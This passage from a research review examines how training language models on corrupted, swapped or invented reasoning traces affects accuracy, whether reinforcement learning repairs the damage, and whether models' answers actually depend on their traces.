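*Beyond the Answer* (2026) refines a student model's own attempts at questions that need evidence from several documents. Four student models from two families performed better when trained on the refined attempts than on the original attempts or on answers alone. The improvement held on the kind of question used in training and on a second benchmark.

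*TraceForge* (Wang, 2026) went further and replaced a stronger teacher's reasoning altogether. The teacher, Anthropic's Fable 5, supplied 5,000 programming examples. Wang trained a Qwen model to write, in the style of the Qwen family, a trace that could have led from a given question to its answer. Wang then trained a second model to distinguish these traces from real ones, and used it to select the most convincing of several candidates. Finally, one Qwen3.5-9B-Base student was trained on Fable 5's own traces and another on the invented ones, with identical questions and answers.

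| Traces and answers | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5's traces, Fable 5's answers | 64.6% | 52.4% |
| Qwen-style traces, Fable 5's answers | 68.3% | 59.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Max's traces, Qwen3.8-Max's answers | 47.0% | 24.6% |
| Qwen-style traces, GPT-6.1-SOL's answers | 59.2% | 60.1% |
| Traces from an earlier method, GPT-6.1-SOL's answers | 3.7% | 6.6% |

The invented traces beat the real ones on both programming tests, but the lead on HumanEval+ is only six problems and each figure comes from a single training run. The student trained on Fable 5's own traces scored 66.5% early in training, fell to 33.5% and then recovered. The lead on MBPP+ is more convincing because it held at all five points where Wang measured it.

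Wang suspects that a student learns more easily from a familiar style. The third row is evidence against style being the main factor, since traces written by Qwen3.8-Max are genuine examples of the family style and gave much worse results. But that row also uses different answers. Another possible explanation is that traces written with the answer already known are more direct. Wang acknowledges that the comparisons don't separate style from the other differences between the traces.

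The last row shows how much the results depend on the rewriting model. According to Wang, the earlier method's traces use a generic voice and numbered steps, and often restate the answer instead of deriving it. The student trained on these traces increasingly repeated itself and fell into loops, even though the traces might look tidy by the usual signs.

None of these comparisons changes readability and nothing else:

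| Comparison | Kept roughly the same | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| Bhambri: raw traces and summaries | questions, source of the reasoning | length, information, style, writer |
| Griot: shortened and cut-off traces | training length, answers | information, style, completeness |
| PART: original and reordered traces | information, most of the wording | order, self-talk, writer |
| Wang: Fable 5's and Qwen-style traces | questions, answers | reasoning, length, style, writer |

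Only Bhambri and colleagues asked people how easy the traces were to follow. PART's participants judged how informative the traces were, and Griot and Wang used no human readers. The evidence that removing or reordering steps makes a trace teach less is therefore much stronger than the evidence that readability itself makes it teach less.

### Whether the student can follow

A trace that is clear to a person may still be too hard for a small model. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured this without changing the text. They gave student models the first 25%, 50% or 75% of a correct solution, sampled four continuations from each point, and counted how often the student reached the right answer. Of the 1,000 solutions, 500 seemed likely to be hard for the smallest student and 500 seemed likely to be easy.

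| Student | Hard solutions | Easy solutions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 48.0% | 94.0% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 72.5% | 98.4% | 85.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 84.8% | 99.1% | 91.9% |

How readable a solution is to a person doesn't depend on which student receives it, so readability can't explain the differences between rows. But the table has no scores for students that saw none of the solution, and larger students would have solved more of the problems unaided. The solution's length and how likely the student already was to give the right answer together explained about 60% of the variation. A student that can continue a solution also may not learn from it.

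Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, ran a similar test on 84,396 traces from 12 reasoning models. Two small models, neither trained to reason at length, received longer and longer openings of each trace and tried to finish the problem. Kimi K2 Thinking's traces helped them most, although they were among the longest and most repetitive. Gemma-3-12B's traces were the shortest, averaging 686 tokens, and ranked seventh in how much they helped.

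Length and leaked answers could produce such a ranking, because a long trace may state the answer many times before it ends. Roytburg and colleagues adjusted for length and, separately, used only trace openings that didn't yet contain the right answer. The order of the models stayed similar, with a rank correlation of 0.73 in the first check and an average of 0.84 in the second (1 means an identical order). DeepSeek-R1, whose traces people had found so tiring on CoTemp, came third of the 12. Small models could hardly get that much help from its traces if the text were meaningless.

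## Reinforcement learning after training on corrupted traces

Most of the experiments so far measured models straight after fine-tuning, before the reinforcement learning that usually follows. Misra and colleagues found that reinforcement learning removed nearly all the damage from corrupted traces. A small model fine-tuned on fully corrupted school mathematics averaged 13.80% accuracy. GRPO on uncorrupted problems then raised this to about 60%, the same as after fine-tuning on correct traces. But the model had probably learned much of this mathematics before either stage.

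### One mistake, carried forward

The model was OLMo-2-1B, a one-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI, and the problems came from GSM8K. The six kinds of planted mistake covered 93.5% of the model's own wrong outputs in a trial run.

In one problem, two thirds of a class have brown eyes, half of those have black hair, and 6 students have both. The correct trace doubles 6 to get 12 students with brown eyes, then multiplies by 3/2 to get a class of 18.

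| Mistake | First step | Second step | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 × 2 = 12 | 12 × 3/2 = 18 | 18 |
| Bad arithmetic | 6 × 2 = 10.41722 | 10.41722 × 3/2 = 15.626 | 15.626 |
| Made-up number | 8 × 2 = 16 | 16 × 3/2 = 24 | 24 |
| Wrong operator | 6 × 2 = 12 | 12 × 3 × 2 = 72 | 72 |
| Misplaced number | 6 × 2 = 12 | 2 × 3/2 = 3 | 3 |
| Extra step | 6 × 2 × 6 = 72 | 72 × 3/2 = 108 | 108 |
| Forgotten step | 6 × 2 = 12 | 12 × 3 = 36 | 36 |

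A program put the mistake in either the first or the last equation and corrupted between 10% and 100% of the examples, in steps of 10 percentage points. The trace, the answer or both could be wrong, which gives 6 × 2 × 10 × 3 = 360 corrupted training sets. Misra and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the model on each of these sets and another on one correct set. They then trained each copy with GRPO, using an outcome reward and eight attempts per question.

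Their main measure is pass@2, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of two attempts is right. If a model has probability p of solving a problem in one attempt, then for that problem

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

and the reported score is the average over all problems. A pass@2 of 60% can mean anything from 37% to 60% on single attempts, depending on how much p varies between problems.

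### Damage and recovery

| Fine-tuning data | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.99% (single attempts) | 35.00% |
| Correct GSM8K traces | 43.61% | 60.71% |
| All examples corrupted, average of 36 sets | 13.80% | about 60% |
| Lowest score from any corrupted set | 0.04% | 58.88% |
| Eight correct sums | not reported | 60.93% |
| Eight false sums | not reported | 69.30% |

The recovery from almost zero is the most striking result. A pass@2 of 0.04% means about one right answer in 5,000 attempts, so only about one in 600 groups of eight attempts would contain one, and the model would learn nothing from the rest. But GRPO ran for 40,000 steps, and at one group per step the model would have produced about 60 useful groups even without improving. A single right answer in a group of eight gets a score of +2.65, so the model could build on its first few successes.

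Before GRPO, training on correct traces with wrong answers did the most harm, followed by wrong traces with wrong answers, and then wrong traces with right answers. This order makes sense if the model learns to copy its answer from the end of the trace. A wrong trace and a wrong answer usually still match, so a model trained on them will copy the correct result when it reasons correctly on a new problem. Training on correct traces with wrong answers instead teaches the model to write something other than the result it has just worked out. Part of the drop to 13.80% may therefore come from wrong final answers after correct reasoning, which GRPO could repair without changing the steps.

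Made-up numbers did less harm than the other mistakes. The program picked them at random from 1 to 1,000, so no wrong number was common, much like the random digits in Li and colleagues' traces. But when the program made operators wrong, it always swapped addition with subtraction and multiplication with division, a rule a model can learn.

Fine-tuning looks much more fragile in Misra and colleagues' experiments than in most of the earlier ones. Two thirds of their corrupted sets include wrong answers, whereas Puduppully and colleagues kept every answer correct. Yu and colleagues' student models did well after training only on wrong answers, but those answers came from a teacher's varied failures. In Misra and colleagues' fully corrupted sets, the model trains on the same kind of mistake in the same place thousands of times.

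### Eight false sums

Misra and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on sets of only 8 to 256 examples that had almost nothing to do with GSM8K. Each three-line example asks for the sum of two numbers, gives a one-line calculation and repeats the result as the answer. In the false version, the result is a random number, as in 655 + 115 = 26.

After GRPO, eleven of these twelve sets gave higher accuracy than any of the 361 GSM8K sets. The exception was the set of eight correct sums, which finished 8.4 points below the set of eight false ones. This gap is hard to explain as a benefit of false arithmetic, and may be due to the choice of examples or to chance. With larger sets, false sums never finished more than 1.1 points below correct ones, and the best result overall (69.82%) came from correct sums.

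The advantage over full GSM8K traces is more consistent, but the two training sets differ in both content and size. With four passes through the data in batches of four, eight examples produce only eight updates to the model, while the full set produces about 7,000. Fine-tuning on eight complete GSM8K traces would have shown whether the advantage came from the simple content or the short training. Misra and colleagues suggest that both mattered, because long training on one style of solution can limit what the model tries during reinforcement learning.

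Other experiments support the point about long training. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) found that models trained for eight passes over the same correct traces scored higher before GRPO than models trained for two, but clearly lower after it. *SPEAR* (2026) reports that a Qwen3-4B model did best when 30% of the data went to fine-tuning and the rest to reinforcement learning. Using a larger share for fine-tuning lowered the final score, though it also left fewer problems for reinforcement learning.

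### Form, function and earlier training

Misra and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning teaches form (the layout of a response), while reinforcement learning finds function (reasoning that works). The scoring supports the claim about form, because a program accepts an answer only if it appears in exactly the expected format after four hash marks. A model can therefore solve a problem and still get no credit. Without fine-tuning, the model wrote badly formatted traces even after GRPO.

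In *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, the report on the model family (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025), the same base model scored 43.8% on GSM8K when its prompt included eight worked examples. That is higher than the 35.00% it reached in two attempts after GRPO alone, and about the same as the 43.61% it reached in two attempts after fine-tuning on thousands of correct traces. The scoring rules may differ, but a prompt that shows the model how to answer seems to provide much of the gain from fine-tuning.

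The gaps also shrink when the model gets more attempts. The best sets of simple sums beat GRPO alone by about 39 points on single attempts and 35 points at pass@2, but by less than 10 points at pass@32, where GRPO alone reached 80.1%. The model without fine-tuning could therefore solve most of the problems at least once in 32 attempts, but it rarely produced a right answer in the right format.

OLMo-2-1B's earlier training counts against the claim that reinforcement learning finds the reasoning by itself. Before its release, the model went through mid-training, a shorter stage after the main pretraining that uses selected data. Walsh and colleagues list GSM8K's training problems in the data for this stage, along with billions of tokens of other mathematics. The model had probably learned how to solve problems like those in the GSM8K test set, though this doesn't mean it had seen the test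 problems themselves.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found direct evidence that such ability can go unused in the seven-billion-parameter OLMo-2. They rewarded its attempts at random and replaced the questions with random tokens, keeping only the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Neither the rewards nor the questions therefore contained any mathematics to learn from. In the best of 32 runs, accuracy on synthetic school problems still rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction too, accuracy never exceeded 23%.

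Random rewards are unreliable, though. With real questions, their average effect ranged from a loss of 12 points to a gain of 27, depending on which mid-training checkpoint the researchers started from. The gap was larger between earlier checkpoints trained with correct rewards. One from early in pretraining gained only 0.4 points on average, while one from the end of pretraining gained 79.5.

Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, examined the internal vectors of a fully trained version of OLMo-2-1B at 13 points during reinforcement learning. The model's accuracy on single attempts rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. Simple classifiers detected planted arithmetic mistakes from the vectors about equally well throughout. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning makes existing ability more reliable, but a three-point gain may be too small to involve much internal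 change.

### Predicting the final accuracy

Across Misra and colleagues' training sets, accuracy before GRPO had almost no correlation with accuracy after it, with coefficients between −0.06 and 0.00 for every number of attempts from 1 to 32. Nearly all the models reached about the same final accuracy, so the earlier scores had little variation to predict.

Kang and colleagues found a much closer relationship between accuracy after fine-tuning and accuracy after GRPO in larger models on seven mathematics benchmarks. For Llama-3-8B, accuracy after fine-tuning explained 43% of the variation in accuracy after GRPO. The fine-tuned models' ranking after GRPO had a rank correlation of 0.69 to 0.78 with their earlier ranking by single-attempt accuracy, and 0.92 to 0.98 with their earlier ranking by pass@64.

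The two results are compatible because the researchers varied different things. Kang and colleagues changed the number, length and repetition of correct traces, which can affect how many problems a model can solve. Misra and colleagues mostly changed whether the same traces were correct, and GRPO could reverse the resulting damage. So the lack of correlation doesn't mean that the choice of fine-tuning data is generally unimportant.

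### When the starting traces matter

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, used reinforcement learning to train two models of similar size on Countdown, a number puzzle for which a model needed more than the right format. Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60% accuracy and Llama-3.2-3B only about 30%. Qwen already checked its results and abandoned failing attempts, while Llama rarely did either.

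Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned Llama on traces by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that demonstrated these behaviours. This brought it up to Qwen's level or above, and traces that ended in wrong answers worked as well as correct ones. On the same puzzle, Chandra and colleagues had found a large gap between correct and incorrect traces after fine-tuning alone. The two studies used different models and traces, but the comparison suggests that reinforcement learning can make up for wrong answers in the starting data when the traces show a useful way of searching.

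Placeholder traces of the same length gave no benefit, and Llama stayed at 30% to 35%. This is consistent with the success of the false sums, because OLMo could already write multi-step solutions to school problems, whereas Llama rarely searched in the way Countdown requires. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that appears in some of the model's attempts, so the starting traces have to supply any useful behaviour the model lacks.

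The number of problems and the quality of the reward matter too. Misra and colleagues had accurate answers to thousands of problems. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested a Llama model in settings where problems were scarce or rewards unreliable. The model needed fine-tuning on explicit reasoning traces, rather than answers alone, to improve substantially. With unreliable rewards, it also needed additional pretraining suited to the task.

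GRPO also does not always undo the harm from fine-tuning on poor traces. *VideoAuto-R1* (2026) describes a model that answers questions about videos. The model scored 66.1%, 71.2% and 56.4% on three benchmarks when trained directly with reinforcement learning, but 61.7%, 64.3% and 53.5% when the developers first fine-tuned it on traces they considered low-quality. Misra and colleagues found that any fine-tuning was better than none, but their base model needed to learn the answer format.

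Good traces can also fail to help. In *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026), fine-tuning an agent on a stronger model's solutions raised its reward during GRPO, but the agent did no better on new tasks than one that had not been fine-tuned first. The paper suggests that the agent had learned patterns specific to the training tasks, which reinforcement learning then amplified.

### Right answers without a check of the reasoning

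Misra and colleagues describe reinforcement learning in their title as unlearning corrupted reasoning, but they graded only the final answers after GRPO. In most multi-step problems, a model that still made the planted mistakes would get the answer wrong, so GRPO probably did remove many of them as accuracy recovered. The result is less clear for the 120 sets that paired wrong traces with right answers, because models trained on them could have learned to write a wrong step and still answer correctly. Nothing in GRPO would have discouraged this, and in some of the maze models it raised accuracy while valid traces became rarer.

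*Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) examined GSM8K traces from a small Qwen model before and after GRPO. The model hadn't been trained on corrupted traces. GPT-4o checked the traces for false assumptions, wrong rules and bad arithmetic. On problems that the model solved only after GRPO, GPT-4o found no errors in about 85% of the traces. However, its labels matched human ones only 57.8% of the time, so the traces may have contained more mistakes than it found.

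## Whether the answers depend on the traces

High accuracy after training on corrupted traces doesn't show whether a model uses the traces it writes. Whether it does probably depends on the kind of corruption. Using the content of a trace swapped in from another problem doesn't help a model lower its training loss, but using a scrambled or partly wrong trace often does. Researchers have rarely tested directly whether models use such traces, so much of this argument is inferred from the training loss.

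### Why a model should ignore swapped traces

Suppose a researcher shuffles the traces across a whole training set, so that the trace z has nothing to do with the problem x or its answer a. Once a model has the problem, the trace adds no information about the answer:

$$P(a \mid x, z) = P(a \mid x)$$

When a problem's trace is swapped for one from an unrelated problem, the trace adds no information about the answer beyond what the problem already gives. The fine-tuning loss on the answer is lowest when the model's probabilities match those in the training data, so the best predictor gives the same answer to a problem whatever the trace contains. This is also true when the swapped trace has the right number of operations, as in one variant by Puduppully and colleagues, because that number already follows from the problem.

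But the equation proves less than it seems to, because the pencil problem has only one right answer, so a predictor with unlimited computing power could ignore even a correct trace. Correct traces still help real networks, which can do only a limited amount of computation in a single pass, so a useful argument has to account for that limit.

Let L(z) be a network's average loss on the answers when the same trace z follows every problem. Swapped traces are independent of the problems and answers, so the network's loss on swapped data is the average of L(z) over all the traces. An average can't be lower than its smallest member:

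$$\mathbb{E}_z[L(z)] \;\ge\; \min_z L(z)$$

For any network trained on swapped traces, there is therefore a fixed trace that could precede every answer, and average accuracy would be at least as high. A maze solver, for example, could write the same log for every maze.

This is a deduction from the loss, not an experimental finding. The trace can still be useful because the network can compute at its positions, as some models do at rows of dots. The network may also fail without a trace because it never trained without one. If the argument holds, replacing the model's trace with one from another problem should leave the answer unchanged, but deleting the trace might change it. A real network only approaches the lowest loss, and it could memorise which traces went with which answers in a finite training set, though that wouldn't help on new problems.

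### When only some traces are swapped

If some of the traces are swapped, the best predictor uses the traces that match their problems and ignores the rest. In a maze, the two kinds are easy to tell apart because a matching trace begins at the right start square. But a real network has to learn from the same data both to read the path from a matching trace and to find the path without one.

Suppose the trained model writes matching traces as often as it saw them in training. If R is its accuracy after a matching trace and D its accuracy after an unrelated one, then

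$$\text{accuracy}(s) = (1-s)\,R(s) + s\,D(s)$$

Suppose also that each skill grows in proportion to the share of examples that train it, reaching 80% when every example does. Accuracy is then 80% when none or all of the traces are swapped, 50% when a quarter or three quarters are, and 40% when half are. If a quarter of the data were enough to learn either skill fully, accuracy would not dip.

Divided practice could therefore explain the U-shaped curve that Valmeekam and colleagues report for their mixtures. They suggest instead that consistency in the traces matters more than correctness. Nobody has tested the divided-practice explanation, and their figures support it only weakly. Models trained with a quarter, half and three quarters of the traces swapped solved at least 22%, 23% and 51% of the mazes for which they wrote no valid trace. The increase could come from more practice at solving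 mazes without a useful log, but it could also arise because the first two models' invalid traces probably included more failed attempts at the right maze. The dip may also be noise, because the three mixtures scored within five points of one another, and retraining other maze models from different starting weights changed some scores by eight or nine points.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

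A right answer after an invalid trace is weak evidence that the model ignored the trace, because the checker rejects a trace for one bad step and the model may have used the other steps.

The pair of word problems with nearly identical traces about canned food is more informative, because the model answered both correctly and the answers differed. But one trace named its quantities b, p and m, and the other b, J and p. A model could in principle use such letters to encode the answer, although training on unrelated traces gives it no reason to. Swapping the two traces and checking whether the answers stayed the same would test this.

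A statistical association between valid traces and right answers doesn't show that the answers depend on the traces either, because a problem's difficulty can affect both. Suppose half the problems are easy, and on these the trace is valid 90% of the time and the answer is right 90% of the time, independently. On the hard half, both figures are 20%. Over all the problems, the answer is right 77% of the time after a valid trace and 28% of the time after an invalid one, even though the trace has no influence on the answer. Conversely, if a model relies on a part of the trace that the checker doesn't score, a chi-squared test like the one by Bhambri and colleagues could find no association even though the answers depend on the traces.

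Kambhampati and colleagues describe retraining on incorrect traces as an "intervention experiment". The intervention is on the training data, so comparing the resulting models shows which traces a model needs to learn from, but not how either model uses its own trace. The two models could be equally accurate even if only one model's answers depend on its trace.

The most direct test is to change the trace before the model answers and see whether the answer changes, keeping the problem fixed so that difficulty can't explain the result. The edited text may still disrupt the model just by being strange, so a good test also needs a harmless edit for comparison. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* included this control and found that replacing the answer in a trace often changed the model's answer. On one dataset, paraphrasing the trace made only 1% to 3% of right answers wrong. After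 the replacement, the models gave the planted answer in 28% to 39% of cases, so the content of the edit mattered.

### Tests on models trained on corrupted traces

Nobody appears to have published a test of this kind on the maze solvers, the school mathematics models or the student models distilled from corrupted traces. The closest is the experiment by Wang, Alazali and Zhong on tiny transformers, whose answers mostly did not depend on their one intermediate number if enough training examples had a wrong one. This result agrees with the argument from the loss.

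For the other models, the evidence is indirect. The best evidence comes from comparing two corruptions in the school mathematics experiment. On problems with fifteen operations, the model trained with 30% of the sentences scrambled was far more accurate than the one trained on swapped traces. Both models write many tokens before the answer, so the extra positions alone can't explain the gap. Only the scrambled traces combine the problem's own numbers with some readable steps, and the model very probably uses them.

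| Training traces | Most relevant evidence | Likely use of the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped | Argument from the loss; near-identical traces before different answers | Content ignored, positions possibly used |
| Opening scrambled | Much higher accuracy than with swapped traces | Numbers and readable steps used |
| 70% of digits random | Higher accuracy than after training without traces | Some content probably used |
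| Wrong final answers | Large gains, with many steps still sound | Steps probably used |
| Wrong steps in question answering | Answer-only training often works as well | Probably little use |
| Dots, with some real traces in training | Accuracy falls when researchers remove dots | Positions used |

Only the result in the last row comes from changing the trace between the question and the answer, and even in that experiment the researchers first retrained one layer of the network.

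### Editing the traces of ordinary models

Most experiments that edit traces use models that weren't trained on corrupted ones. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected traces from three large models and gave each model altered versions of its own. They then added "Thus, the answer is" so that the model had to answer at once and couldn't reason afresh. With no trace, DeepSeek-V3.1 solved 46% of the problems when it could write freely and none when it had to answer at once.

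These are the scores on AIME 2025, with ten traces for each of the 30 problems:

| Trace supplied | OLMo-3.1-32B | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.0% | 91.3% | 88.7% |
| Lines shuffled | 78.0% | 90.9% | 89.7% |
| Words shuffled | 77.7% | 62.2% | 89.7% |
| Tokens shuffled | 1.3% | 3.3% | 16.3% |
| Random tokens | 0.0% | 12.5% | 0.0% |
| No trace | 0.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% |

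The models depend on the content of the trace here, since an equal number of random tokens is nearly useless. The order of the lines hardly matters in mathematics but matters more in programming, where shuffling them lowered the three models' scores by 9.6, 6.9 and 2.5 points. However, the paper's abstract reports a loss of less than half a point.

The experiment by Chen and colleagues measures how well a model extracts an answer from completed work, not how it does the work. A finished trace usually contains the answer, and a model can find it even when the lines are shuffled. A student trained on shuffled steps, however, has to write steps before the ones they depend on, so the experiment doesn't contradict the damage that Li and colleagues found from such training. Hiding every digit reduced accuracy to zero, but AIME answers are whole numbers, so this also hid the answer.

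Garcia (2026) argues in *The Last Word Often Wins* that many editing experiments share this problem. On 300 school word problems, putting errors in the last third of the trace lowered a small Qwen model's accuracy by 76 points. When Garcia removed only the line stating the answer before adding similar errors, accuracy fell by just 4 points. Most of the 76-point drop therefore reflects dependence on that one line rather than on the final reasoning steps.

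Garcia also gave models correct reasoning followed by a wrong final answer. Models with 7 billion parameters almost never recovered the right answer. Phi-4, with 14 billion, followed the wrong answer 30% of the time, and a Qwen model with 32 billion did so about 1% of the time. The smallest model Chen and colleagues used also had 32 billion parameters, which may explain why inserting false answers three times as often as the true one did not reduce accuracy.

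Garcia recommends measuring accuracy with the question alone, recording where the trace states its answer, and corrupting each part of the trace in turn. The first check is especially important for models trained on swapped traces. If a model solves a problem equally well without the trace, its accuracy after the trace is edited is weak evidence of whether it normally uses the trace.

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, rewrote traces in short and long versions with the same steps, then had four models finish from each. The long versions usually improved results by 1 to 4 points. When they hid every number to prevent simple copying, the benefit roughly tripled on four arithmetic benchmarks. Filler of the same length gave no such benefit, so the improvement came from the wording rather than the extra length. However, the models hadn't been trained with filler,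 and most of the effects are small.

Wang and Reid also compared shorter and longer traces that a model had written itself, both following the same plan. For 13 independently trained reasoning models, the longer traces lowered accuracy by 0.5 points on average. When longer traces helped, the extra text tended to check results, while restating or elaborating a step made no difference. This supports the view that ordinary models use particular content in the trace, but it also means much of a trace can be unnecessary.

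How much the answers depend on the traces varies with the task. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports that cutting off late steps removed mostly padding when the answer was simple and settled early, but real computation when the model was still working it out. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) measured how strongly each internal vector in small transformers affected the answer. On some tasks, models trained with correct traces showed no clear link between particular tokens and the answer. On a task that chained two facts, the link was strong and followed the order of the steps. Training on correct traces therefore doesn't guarantee that the model uses each step.

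### Traces as stored state

A model can depend heavily on a trace that makes no sense to a reader. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares the model to a person whose memory resets every ten seconds while they solve a problem on a whiteboard. The person can add one word to the board before each reset, and then has only the board to continue from. The words must be useful to that person, but they don't have to record every calculation or mean what an observer thinks they mean.

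Their example is the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, in which each number follows from the earlier ones. A program could write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 instead, subtracting 10 from every entry before each calculation and adding 10 to the result. A checker for Catalan numbers would reject every entry, yet changing the 15 would change every later entry. The program could also write only every second number and recalculate the missing ones. In both cases the trace is necessary for the answer but doesn't accurately describe the calculation.

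Levy and colleagues' view that a trace stores information for the model to retrieve later fits scrambled traces well, since a model can retrieve a value from text that nobody else can read. It fits swapped traces poorly, because the stored information has to include something about the current problem, and fine-tuning on unrelated traces teaches a model to write text that doesn't. A model is also unlikely to develop a private code during fine-tuning, because the training data determine every token of the trace. Levy and colleagues present no experiments showing which models store information this way.

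Reinforcement learning removes that obstacle, because an outcome reward reinforces any trace that leads to a right answer. Valmeekam and colleagues applied GRPO to the maze solver they had trained on fully swapped Wilson traces. Its accuracy on Wilson mazes rose from 83.3% to 99.5%, though it still produced no valid traces. The model trained on correct traces reached only 89.6%. The model trained on swapped traces may have begun to store useful information in its invalid traces, or it may have become better at solving mazes without them. Exchanging the traces of two mazes before the model answers would help distinguish these explanations.

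## Other explanations for the high accuracy

A model trained on swapped traces can answer well even though the traces contain nothing about the problem. Its accuracy must have another source, and there are at least six possibilities. More than one can apply to the same model, but each leads to a different prediction.

| Explanation | What researchers should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| The task needed no trace | Answer-only training works about as well |
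| Extra tokens give room to compute | Dots of the same length work about as well |
| The corruption left enough information | Accuracy falls as more of the original content disappears |
| Training brought out existing ability | The effect depends on the model's earlier training and is absent in models that start from random weights |
| Predicting traces is a useful lesson | The model does better even when it writes no trace at test time |
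| The examples taught the answer format | Worked examples in the prompt, or more lenient scoring, give much of the same gain |

In most of the experiments, the high accuracy can be explained by the model's ability to answer without a trace or by useful content that remained in the corrupted traces. The maze solvers trained from random weights are the main exception.

### Random rewards and existing ability

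Fine-tuning on bad traces could improve a pretrained model just by getting it to use knowledge it already has. The clearest evidence that this can happen comes from reinforcement learning with useless rewards.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba mathematics model. They replaced the usual reward for correct answers with rewards that were less and less related to correctness. The model scored 49.4% on MATH500 before this training.

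| Condition for a reward | Gain on MATH500, in points |
|---|---|
| The answer is right | 29.1 |
| The answer matches the most common of 64 earlier attempts | 27.1 |
| The answer matches a chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| The output has an answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The chosen wrong answers were ones the model itself often gave, so rewarding them may have reinforced reasoning that was mostly sound. That can't explain the high accuracy when a coin toss decided the reward, because a coin toss contains no information about mathematics.

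Shao and colleagues traced part of the gain to what they call code reasoning, in which the model writes Python code and makes up the output because it can't run the code. Before training, the model did this in 65% of its answers and got 60.9% of them right, compared with 28.0% of the others. After training with random rewards, it wrote code in up to 95.6% of its answers. If its accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this shift alone would have raised its score to 59.5%, accounting for about half of the 21.4-point gain.

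Making the model begin its answer by proposing to use Python raised its score by 15 points without any training. The same opening lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. But code can't be the whole explanation, because the gain on MATH500 was as large as before when Shao and colleagues rewarded the chosen wrong answers only in outputs without Python.

Random rewards should cancel out, because GRPO's scores average zero within each group. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to clipping, the rule that limits how far one update can move the model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a limit of 20%. If a token starts with a probability of 50%, clipping blocks further increases once updates have raised it above 60%, and further decreases once they have lowered it below 40%, so the two effects balance.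 For a token that starts at 85%, the lower limit is 68%, but the upper limit would be 102%, which no probability can reach. Clipping can therefore block decreases in that token's probability but never increases, so it favours whatever the model was already likely to write.

When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards no longer gave the same steady gain. But results varied a lot between runs, and some runs improved by chance.

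The gains also depended on the model family. OLMo-2 and Llama models gained little from random or wrong rewards, and some got worse. This matters for the experiments on corrupted traces because Li and colleagues used only a Qwen student, and Yu and colleagues used Qwen models for three of their four main students.

Later researchers disagree about what the rewards brought out. Wu and colleagues argue that it was mainly memory of the test. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, and it completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The Qwen model completed none of the problems in the newer AIME 2025. Shao and colleagues' weak and spurious rewards had also changed the AIME 2025 score by only −0.4 to +4.5 points. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise describes the effect as the activation of memorised answers.

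Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems with five or ten steps. Only accurate rewards produced steady improvement on them, and rewarding every wrong answer quickly ruined the model. They conclude that strong mathematical ability can't explain the gains on MATH500. That conclusion is too strong, because the new problems also differ from MATH500 in kind. One has the answer 8586.00036544592, and habits that help with competition problems may be useless for calculating such numbers. Mao and colleagues also got large gains from random rewards on synthetic school problems with an OLMo-2 model, which memory can't explain.

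Some of the gain is recovery from a low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat template, the fixed text that marks the user's and the model's turns, considerably lowered the untrained model's score. Much of the gain from training only brought the score back to its level without the template. According to *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by the same group as the original study, a prompt of meaningless placeholder text raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 19.4 points without any training, almost as much as random rewards did. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who compared the starting scores in several such papers with official figures, argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat a prompt with a few worked examples, which requires no training.

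*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipping makes a model more confident, but that confidence alone doesn't make it more accurate. It also proposes a way random rewards could help even when a model hasn't memorised the test questions. A review, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), calls the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. Shao and colleagues now describe the gains more cautiously, warning in their revised abstract of February 2026 that large gains on Qwen models may not reflect any real improvement in capability.

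Whichever account is right, a large gain after training a pretrained model on corrupted traces is weak evidence that the model learned anything from them, especially if it is a Qwen model tested on an old benchmark. This problem doesn't arise with models trained from random weights, because they have no earlier training to draw on.

### Rationales that come after the answer

Training on traces might also help by changing the model's weights, even if the model never uses a trace at test time. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024) tested this in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* by placing the trace after the answer instead of before it.

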